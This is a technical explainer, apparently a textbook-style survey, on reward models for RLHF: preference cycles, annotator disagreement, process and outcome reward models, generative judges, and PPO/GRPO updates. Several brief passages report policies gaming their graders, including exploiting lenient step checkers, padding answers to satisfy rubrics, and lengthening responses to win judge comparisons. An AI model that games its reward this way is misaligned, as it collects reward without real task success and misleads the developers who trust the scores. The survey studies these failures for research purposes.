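The Bradley–Terry model requires more than transitivity. Score differences add up, so two comparisons determine a third. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Each rate corresponds to a difference of 1 point, so A and C differ by 2 points, and the model must predict that people choose A over C 88% of the time.

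That is often a reasonable guess, but it can be badly wrong when two responses are nearly identical. Suppose B is a copy of A with one typo, and C takes a completely different approach. If 95% of people choose A over B, and people split evenly between B and C, the model must predict that 95% would choose A over C. But correcting a typo would win over few of the people who preferred C's approach, so the true figure might be 52%. A large difference in scores can mean that one response is much better, or only that a small advantage is easy to see.

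Preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, with equal numbers of comparisons. The best-fitting model must predict the same total number of wins for each response as appears in the data. Each response wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, which is half overall. The model therefore gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as if nobody had any preference. The error is larger if the dataset has no comparisons between C and A. The model then ranks A above B and B above C, and predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, although C actually wins 70% of the time.

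Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. If three annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. They also prove that, for three or more annotators and a broad family of probability distributions over their rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

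This result is less damaging than it sounds. If three labellers rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Ten responses contain 120 groups of three, so random rankings would probably produce a cycle somewhere, but most groups would still have a clear order. Real annotators also agree more than random ones. It is hard to tell how common cycles are in practice because many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt.

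AI judges can produce apparent preference cycles too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes them to a mixture of orderings, each consistent on its own.

### Annotators who want different things

Suppose 60% of annotators favour A and choose it nine times in ten, while the other 40% favour B just as strongly. A then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the comparisons. A would also win 58% if every annotator were nearly indifferent and chose it 58% of the time. In both cases the reward model learns to score A 0.32 points above B, although each group in the divided population prefers its own choice by 2.20 points.

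Asking the same person about the same pair twice would distinguish the two populations, because people in the divided population would repeat their choice 82% of the time. Asking how strong each preference is also helps, because a divided population produces strong preferences in both directions. Collecting more votes on the pair from new annotators wouldn't distinguish them, because any two people agree 51% of the time in both populations.

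Zhang, Wang and colleagues used preference strengths of this kind to study two datasets, MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Not counting slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. The researchers read samples of the disagreements and found that over 75% involved matters such as length and complexity, or prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation. For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the database, and the other displayed a command prompt. An annotator could reasonably prefer either, so treating disagreement as noise is wrong for much of this data.

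Standard reward models remained confident even when annotators were divided. On average, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave its higher-scored response a 0.84 probability of winning when annotators agreed and 0.76 when most of them called the pair a tie. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained their own Bradley–Terry models on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice. On MultiPref, this lowered the average probability from 0.79 to 0.67 for pairs with agreement and from 0.66 to 0.58 for ties. The model became less confident overall, but it was still poor at telling pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on.

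In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what a score represents when annotators disagree because of hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as an annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. The paper proves that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that uses each option's average probability of beating the others.

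Borda count can rank one response above another that most annotators prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%, and the reward model scores it above A. If C weren't in the data, A would score above B. The majority's preferences contain no cycle, so a score that matches them exists, but the usual training doesn't produce it. Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, A would come first.

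Comparisons also lose information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from the preferences of its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. If the information is worth −1 to the 80% who don't need it and +10 to the 20% who do, its average value is +1.2. But responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

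However, the two orders often agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that they match when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. They also note that giving extra weight to whoever cares most could be dangerous. Still, a score learned from a divided population depends on who the annotators were and which responses they compared, and the score alone doesn't show either.

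### New prompts and stated preferences

Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models generalise to new annotators from the same pool. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a harder test of whether the score changes appropriately when the user wants something different. Its benchmark has 1,097 items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

For each item, language models answered the same basic request in four clearly different styles, varying the formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each one that made it the most suitable of the four. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so each item has 12 prompts.

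Each of the four responses is the right one for a quarter of the prompts, so a reward model can't do well by recognising good writing in general. A model that ranked the responses in the same order for every prompt would get exactly half the pairs right and pick the best response a quarter of the time. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and judges.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Best of four chosen (%) | Same ranking for all three phrasings (%) |
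| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any fixed ranking | 50.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each separately | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |

The first of the three measured models had the highest pairwise accuracy of the 24, at 69.97%, and the second was best at choosing among four responses, at 49.27%. Both results are well above those of a fixed ranking, so the models do respond to what the prompt asks for. When choosing among four, however, they were still wrong about half the time, even though the prompt stated the preference. Rephrasing a prompt often changed the ranking, especially when a large language model ranked all four responses together. The Skywork model did worst on reasoning, with 65.9% of pairs correct, compared with about 73% on chat and safety. All the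 reasoning responses had passed correctness checks, so they differed only in style.

Some of these errors may come from the benchmark itself. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the quality control, and Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% of the data by hand. The results also concern preferences that users state explicitly. Stating a preference adds hidden context to the input, which is the simplest remedy for disagreement, but many users won't do it.

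### Distributions and separate scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model give each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some people love and others hate should get a large $s$. A second version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several fixed score values.

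They tested both on Anthropic's comparisons, without indicating in the training data that annotators had judged half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In the mean-and-deviation version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on only helpfulness comparisons, 77% after only harmlessness comparisons, and 53% after both. The lower figure for the combined data showed that the method had detected the hidden conflict. They then used "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, to test whether the models preferred harmful responses.

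| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response (%) | Picked the more helpful response on ordinary prompts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One score, helpfulness data | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| One score, harmlessness data | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| One score, both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Categorical distribution, both, average score | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical distribution, both, 1st percentile | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Judging a response by the 1st percentile of its distribution penalises responses that do very badly by one of the two standards. This nearly halved the rate for the ordinary combined model, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 points. The test measured which response the reward model scored higher, and didn't involve training a chatbot on the scores.

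The main drawback of predicting a distribution of scores is that comparisons don't determine it. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that two extra labels per response solve this problem, one for whether the response clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. A response that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. If those rates are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4.

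In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7% on RewardBench, a model with distributions but no extra labels scored 73.2%, and a model with both scored 82.1%. The last gain is hard to interpret because the labels came from a strong existing reward model whose judgements weren't used to train the other two. Part of the gain may come from what the new model learned from the existing one.

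Developers can also train reward models to score different qualities separately. The harmlessness model in the table was excellent at rejecting jailbreaks but no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so separate scores preserve information that a single score loses. Using them requires recording which standard each label reflects and deciding how much each quality counts. A fixed weighted sum combines the scores into one number again, but the weights are explicit and developers can change them.

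### Scores for particular people

Another approach is to include the annotator in the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a simple version that multiplies the difference in scores by each annotator's reliability. If two responses are 1 point apart, an annotator with a reliability of 2 chooses the higher-scoring one 88% of the time, and an annotator with a reliability of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. This allows for carelessness but not for different tastes, since everyone with a positive reliability still favours the same response.

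Personalised reward models let the score depend on information about the person, so A can score higher for one user and B for another. They would handle the 60–40 split correctly, given enough data about each person or group. Getting that data is the main difficulty, because most people supply few comparisons and the developer has to collect and keep information about them. Liu, Shi and Sun argue that it is harder to decide whether to estimate an average over everyone, a score for each group, a score for each person, or some compromise that protects minorities, and more data doesn't settle that choice.

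### Preferences without a single score

A model can also take two responses together as input and predict which one people will choose, without scoring either by itself. This kind of model can represent cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 predictions, while a reward model only has to compute 16 scores. The prediction can also depend on which response comes first.

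*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by giving each response a list of numbers, or vector, and calculating preferences from pairs of vectors. In the simplest case, each response is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that one beats another is the sine of the angle between them. Three points 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, a probability of 70%. A model fitting a single score per response to this cycle would rate all three equally. The vector method needs only one pass through the model per response, and swapping the two responses always reverses the prediction.

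On four datasets built to contain cycles, the vector model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. No single score can exceed 67% on a perfect three-way cycle, because any ranking gets at least one of the three pairs wrong. On RewardBench, which wasn't built around cycles, the vectors raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) takes a related approach, separating preferences into a part that a score can represent and a cyclic part.

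Without a single score, there may be no "best response", so training needs a different goal. Nash learning from human feedback sets up a game between two policies, each trained to produce the response that people would prefer to the other's. For the 70% cycle, the game's solution gives each response a third of the time. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that the solution mixes responses if and only if no response beats all the others by a majority. In the divided population, A wins 58% of comparisons, so the solution is always A and the 40% who favour B never get B.

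Better modelling of preferences doesn't guarantee a better policy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used their 8-billion-parameter vector model to train a Llama 3 policy for three rounds, then had an AI judge compare its responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. The policy won 41.5% of the time, compared with 38.6% for one trained with a Bradley–Terry model. But its responses were 65% longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was 39.0%, below the Bradley–Terry policy's 40.4%.

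## Correctness predictors, step graders and written judgements

The reward models described so far learn from people's choices between responses. Researchers also use the name for models that predict whether a final result is correct and for models that predict whether each reasoning step is correct. Value functions, which predict how much reward a policy will earn, look almost identical to reward models in code. The table compares all four, largely following Lambert's *Reward Modeling*.

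| Model | What it predicts | Labels it needs | Loss | When it gives output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference reward model | Which response people would choose | Preference pairs | Bradley–Terry | Once, at the end |
| Outcome reward model | Chance that the final result is correct | One right-or-wrong label per response | Cross-entropy at every token | After every token |
| Process reward model | Chance that each reasoning step is correct | A label for each step | Cross-entropy at the end of each step | After every step |
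| Value function | Future reward if the current policy continues | Rewards earned by the policy's own responses | Squared error | After every token |

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for yes-or-no labels. If a model assigns probability $p$ to "correct", the loss is $-\ln p$ when the label is "correct" and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is "incorrect".

### One lucky solution, graded four ways

Suppose a prompt asks for 16/64 + 1/4, and the policy writes this solution:

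1. Start by simplifying 16/64.
2. Cancel the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, which leaves 1/4.
3. 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

The result is right, but step 2 is invalid. Cancelling digits would also turn 15/54 into 1/4, which is false.

A preference model gives a complete response a single score, say 1.3, which means little without the score of another response to the same prompt. The error in step 2 lowers the score only if the model learned in training to penalise such errors, which depends on whether annotators noticed them.

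For an outcome reward model, the label is "correct", because 1/2 matches the reference result. Training applies that label to every token, including those in step 2. If the model gives step 2 a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and training raises the probability further. A process reward model has a separate label for step 2, "incorrect", so the same prediction has a loss of 2.30 and training lowers the probability. After training, the process model might give the three steps 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90. Multiplying these gives the whole solution a score of 0.04, even though its result is correct.

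A value function predicts the reward a response will eventually receive. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. After step 2 the working contains a true equation, 16/64 = 1/4, so almost any continuation will reach 1/2 and the value should be close to 1. The value also depends on the policy. If the policy can finish correctly from step 1 in 40% of attempts early in training and 90% later, the value after step 1 should rise from 0.4 to 0.9, while the process label for step 1 remains "correct". Developers therefore keep training the value function on the policy's latest responses. Algorithms such as PPO use it to judge whether a response did better than expected.

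Partway through a solution, an outcome model predicts how likely the solution is to end up correct if the policy that wrote its training solutions were to finish it. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) uses this by training a model on outcome labels to evaluate unfinished solutions.

The names don't reliably show how developers trained a model. Lambert counts a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss as a preference model, even if the training pairs are correct and incorrect solutions, because it learns only to order responses. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that training an outcome or process model doesn't require the matching kind of label. PRIME, a method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), derives rewards for individual steps from outcome labels alone.

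### Step labels against outcome labels

Lucky solutions also occur in practice. In an example from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a policy had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six masks by two and got the right total.

Uesato and colleagues found little difference between outcome and process reward models on grade-school word problems. The policy wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a reward model helped to pick one. The final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with an outcome model and 14.1% with a process model. Among solutions with correct final answers, annotators found a reasoning error in 4.4% and 3.5% respectively, a difference well within the noise. The outcome model's predictions matched human step labels more often (85%)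 than the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. Most of the solutions they saw had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process model. The resulting public dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The team trained a process model on it, starting from base GPT-4. When this model chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with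 100 solutions each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common final answer.

These two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process model in place of human annotators to label the same solutions both step by step and by outcome. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large model were also better than labels based only on the final answer, because the model could reject solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

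The likely reason is that an outcome label shows only that a wrong solution has an error somewhere, while step labels show where it is. Lightman and colleagues think this also explains the earlier result, since in their data a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better as their number grew. But they tested only how well the models chose among finished solutions, and didn't use the scores to train a policy.

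### Step graders in 2025 and 2026

Human step labels are expensive, so later projects mostly generated them automatically. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the common method, in which a language model completes the solution $N$ times from a given step. If $M$ of the completions reach the correct result, the step gets the value $M/N$. This value measures how often the model succeeds from that step, not whether the step is correct. Step 2 of the fraction example would probably get 8 out of 8, while a valid step in a very hard problem could get 0 out of 8.

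Zhang, Zheng and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team measured the effect of this difference in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They trained 7-billion-parameter process models on labels from three sources and tested them on two tasks. The first was to find the first mistake in a solution or recognise that there was none. The F1 score for this task is high only if a model does well on both flawed and correct solutions. The second task was to choose one of eight solutions.

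| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Finding the first mistake (F1) | Chosen solution has the correct result (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated attempts from each step | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Of the three kinds of label, human labels were the best for finding mistakes but, by a small margin, the worst for choosing solutions. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues explain that the selection test counts only the final answer, so a model gets no credit for rejecting solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. None of the three led to better choices than taking the most common answer, which was correct 66.2% of the time.

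The team then kept only the solutions for which repeated attempts and the AI judge agreed on where the mistake was, about 40% of the data. Their final 72-billion-parameter process model had an F1 score of 78.3 and chose a correct solution 69.3% of the time. An outcome model of the same size did so 68.9% of the time, so the process model had almost none of the large advantage on this test that Lightman and colleagues had found. Lucky solutions were still difficult for the process model, which found the flawed step in only 58.1% of them. A general reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini, did better than this specialised step grader when prompted to check solutions, with an F1 score of 87.9.

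Process models have had mixed results as a source of reward in reinforcement learning. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, address one weakness, which is that many process models treat everything after a mistake as wrong, although reasoning models often correct themselves. Their model predicts two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, that it breaks sound reasoning, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs an earlier mistake. The probability that the reasoning is sound after step $t$ is then

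$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If the reasoning is certainly sound at first and a step has a 0.9 probability of breaking it, $p$ falls to 0.10. If the next step has a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.05, $p$ rises to 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.82. Because the final value depends on every step, outcome labels also help train the predictions for earlier steps.

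Gan and colleagues used step scores only for prompts on which every sampled solution had failed a check of its final result, and used the check alone for all others. Training with only the check raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 59.2% to 63.0%. Adding an ordinary process model gave 59.0%, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model gave 63.3%, and the new method gave 65.4%. The new method's improvement over the check alone came entirely from AIME, a small set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. Average accuracy on the other five benchmarks fell slightly, from 70.9% to 70.7%.

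Gan and colleagues took this restricted use of step scores from *VeriGate* (2026), which notes that a process model's systematic biases can still affect training on the prompts where it is active. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a process model is a learned grader, so it brings back the risk of exploitation that checked rewards were meant to remove. The direction of its errors seems to matter. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), policies exploited step checkers that were too lenient, while overly strict ones only weakened the training signal. Those experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model and a narrow task based on permit-and-forbid rules.

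### Judges that write their verdicts

A generative judge is a language model that gives its verdict as text. In the simplest version, the judge reads instructions $c$, a prompt $x$ and two responses labelled A and B, and its next token is the verdict. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, where $w$ is the verdict and $l$ is the label of the response people preferred:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(w = l \mid c, x, y_A, y_B)$$

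If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.8 and people chose A, the loss is 0.22. The judge needs no new output layer, and a developer can change its standard of judgement by rewriting the instructions.

A judge can also write out its reasoning before the verdict. In the fraction example, it could test the cancelling rule on 15/54 and see that it fails. A scalar reward model, which outputs only a score, has to compute it in a single pass. Training judges to imitate human explanations didn't help in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments. Reinforcement learning instead lets the judge find its own way of reasoning. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the recorded preference, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if the output has the wrong format. Nobody has to write example reasoning, but the judge also earns full reward for a correct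 verdict with bad reasons, just as an outcome model accepts a solution that reaches the right answer by luck.

Judges can also grade a response against a rubric, a list of written criteria. For a request to explain opportunity cost, a rubric might give 3 points for defining it as the value of the best alternative given up, 2 for a concrete example and 1 for staying under 150 words. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. A response that lacks only the example gets 4 out of 6, or 0.67. This method scores a response without comparing it to another, and the developer can see why the response lost points.

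A rubric that gives points only for including things can encourage a policy to pad its answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* therefore recommends pairing rewards for coverage with a term for precision.

### Accuracy and cost

The argument for replacing scalar models with judges is that evaluation often requires reasoning, and a judge can spend more computation on a difficult comparison. Judges may also need less preference data. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on 20,000 examples, while Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million preference pairs. The table compares 8-billion-parameter versions of both, built on Qwen3. RM-Bench tests whether models detect small differences in content and ignore style, and JudgeBench tests whether they recognise correct responses to difficult problems.

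| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| Judge, immediate verdict | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Judge, always reasons first | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Judge, reasons when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |

Reasoning made the judge much more accurate, but the judge still outperformed the scalar model only on RM-Bench. According to Lambert's textbook, judges tend to trail scalar models on such tests. These results suggest that the best judges and the best scalar models are now close in accuracy, at least at this size.

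Judges take far more compute to run. Wu and colleagues' judge took 0.12 seconds to give an immediate verdict and 27 seconds with reasoning. At those speeds, running 250,000 comparisons one after another would take about 8 hours without reasoning and 1,900 hours with it. Running many comparisons at once would reduce both times, but the judge would still generate far more text when it reasons.

The hybrid in the last row of the table reduces this overhead by reasoning only when necessary. The judge first gives an immediate verdict, and the system measures confidence by the difference between the probabilities of "A" and "B" and by how little probability went to other tokens. If both measures are low, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which makes the judge reason before deciding again. In tests, 38.9% of comparisons ended with the immediate verdict, and 3.8% of those verdicts were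 wrong.

The hybrid used 22.5% fewer tokens than a judge that always reasoned, with no loss of average accuracy. It saved 39.1% on RewardBench but only 6.2% on JudgeBench, so difficult comparisons still used almost as many tokens as full reasoning. At an average of 19 seconds per comparison, the hybrid is a reasonable choice for labelling a dataset once, but it is much harder to justify for scoring millions of responses during training, because its average accuracy is only 1.1 points higher than the scalar model's.

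### Turning verdicts into rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, but a judge that compares two responses only picks the better one. Developers can ask the judge to rate each response separately, but this loses some of the benefit of comparison. In the RMGAP tests, Qwen3-235B did worse with separate ratings than with comparisons.

Another method has a judge compare each sampled response with a reference response from the same policy, and uses the probability of the judge's verdict token as the reward. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.7, response A gets a reward of 0.7. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these probabilities often collapse when the judge reasons before giving its verdict, and no longer show how much better one response is than the other.

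A likely explanation is that the written reasoning usually determines the verdict, so after a paragraph that ends by favouring A, the token "A" is almost certain. Suppose the judge's reasoning favours A in 70% of attempts and B in the rest, and the verdict token that matches the reasoning has a probability of 0.99. The average reward for response A over many attempts would be 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70, but a single attempt gives it either 0.99 or 0.01.

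RRC, short for ranking-based reward construction, ignores the probabilities and counts wins. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, the judge compares them in pairs, and each response's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats:

$$r(x, y_i) = a \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the judge prefers $y_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is a scaling constant. The judge can also repeat each comparison and take the majority verdict. If the verdicts form a cycle, the method overrides those with the least support. A second version counts wins against a fixed set of "anchor" responses from a reference policy.

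Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy with each type of reward. The reward models also had 8 billion parameters and all learned from the same human preferences, but the judges learned from the annotators' written explanations as well. On AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares the policy's responses with another model's. MATH-500 contains problems whose answers can be checked.

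| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 42.0 |
| Judge, verdict probability after reasoning | 35.8 | 41.2 |
| Judge, verdict probability without reasoning | 35.1 | 43.6 |
| Judge, wins among sampled responses | 38.7 | 46.4 |
| Judge, wins among sampled responses, eight votes | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| Judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 47.8 |
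| Judge, wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 48.6 |

The improvement on MATH-500 matters because it can't come from the policy learning to produce what an AI judge prefers. The largest gain on AlpacaEval 2, from 35.8% to 41.3%, required anchors and eight votes per comparison. Counting wins among the sampled responses, with one vote per comparison, gave 38.7%.

When a judge's verdicts are consistent, four responses compared with one another always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, however far apart they are in quality. Win counts therefore don't reflect the size of the gaps in this case, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that they do. Anchors can preserve some information about the gaps, since two similar responses will often beat the same anchors. But they don't necessarily save computation, since comparing 16 responses with eight anchors takes 128 comparisons, slightly more than the 120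 needed to compare every pair of responses.

Part of the gain may come from making more comparisons, since the probability method makes one per response and win counting makes several, even without repeated votes. The main experiments don't include a version that averages verdict probabilities over the same number of comparisons, which would show how much of the improvement comes from counting wins.

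## The score as the target of reinforcement learning

The standard objective for reinforcement learning with a reward model combines the average score with the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses to the training prompts. The reward model stays fixed, so the policy can raise this average only by producing high-scoring responses more often. With this term alone, the best policy would always produce the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that such a policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's errors instead of improving. The second term limits this drift. Reward models usually learn from responses much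 like the reference model's, so their scores are most trustworthy on similar responses.

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so developers estimate it from responses sampled from the policy. For each response, they subtract its log probability under the reference model from its log probability under the policy. The average of this difference over many samples approximates the KL divergence. If a response has a log probability of −80 under the policy and −95 under the reference model, the difference is 15 nats. With β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.3, which reduces a score of 2.0 to a reward of 1.7. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token, so it fell on the words where the policy had drifted from the reference model.

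The KL penalty can be very small. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a coefficient of 0.001, and the KL divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points. The Anthropic team suspected that it might be unnecessary.

### One training step

A step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy writes one or more responses to each, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline $b$, an estimate of the score the policy would normally get on that prompt. The result is the advantage, $A = r - b$, which is positive for a response that did better than expected. Finally, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

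$$A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert explains that the gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely, and the number multiplying it sets how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it. After the update, the policy generates new responses and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches.

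Subtracting a baseline matters because raw scores can all have the same sign. If two responses score 7.1 and 7.3, an update without a baseline pushes both up hard, although the only useful information is the difference of 0.2. The baseline doesn't bias the update. The probabilities of all responses always sum to 1, so

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

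and any number that is the same for every response to a prompt contributes nothing on average. It does affect how much the updates vary from one sample to the next, and a good baseline makes them much less noisy.

Subtracting a baseline for each prompt also removes the arbitrary offsets between prompts that training on comparisons leaves in the scores. The reward model then only has to compare responses to the same prompt, which is what it was trained to do.

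The update uses the score only as a number, which is why a checking program or a judge can take the reward model's place.

### PPO and GRPO on the same four scores

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a value function's prediction of the score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which became popular with reasoning models, has no value function. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score is the baseline. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation:

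$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four responses to a prompt score 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0. The scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Suppose also that PPO's value function predicted 1.2 for this prompt.

| Response | Score | PPO: score minus predicted value | Score minus group mean | GRPO: divided by standard deviation |
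| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −1.07 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.53 |
| C | 1.5 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3.0 | +1.8 | +1.5 | +1.60 |

PPO and GRPO both make response D more likely and A and B less likely. PPO also reinforces C, because it scored higher than the value function predicted, while GRPO leaves C's probability about the same, because its score was average for the group. Neither treatment of C is clearly right, since the value function may be out of date and the mean of four scores is a noisy estimate of the policy's average score.

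A value function can also divide the credit within a response. Suppose its prediction for D is 1.2 at the start, 1.4 after the opening paragraph and 2.6 after a well-chosen example, and the final score is 3.0. In the simplest version of PPO's calculation, the advantage is 0.2 for the opening, 1.2 for the example and 0.4 for the ending, which add up to the total advantage of 1.8. GRPO gives every token in D the same advantage, 1.60, whether or not that token helped.

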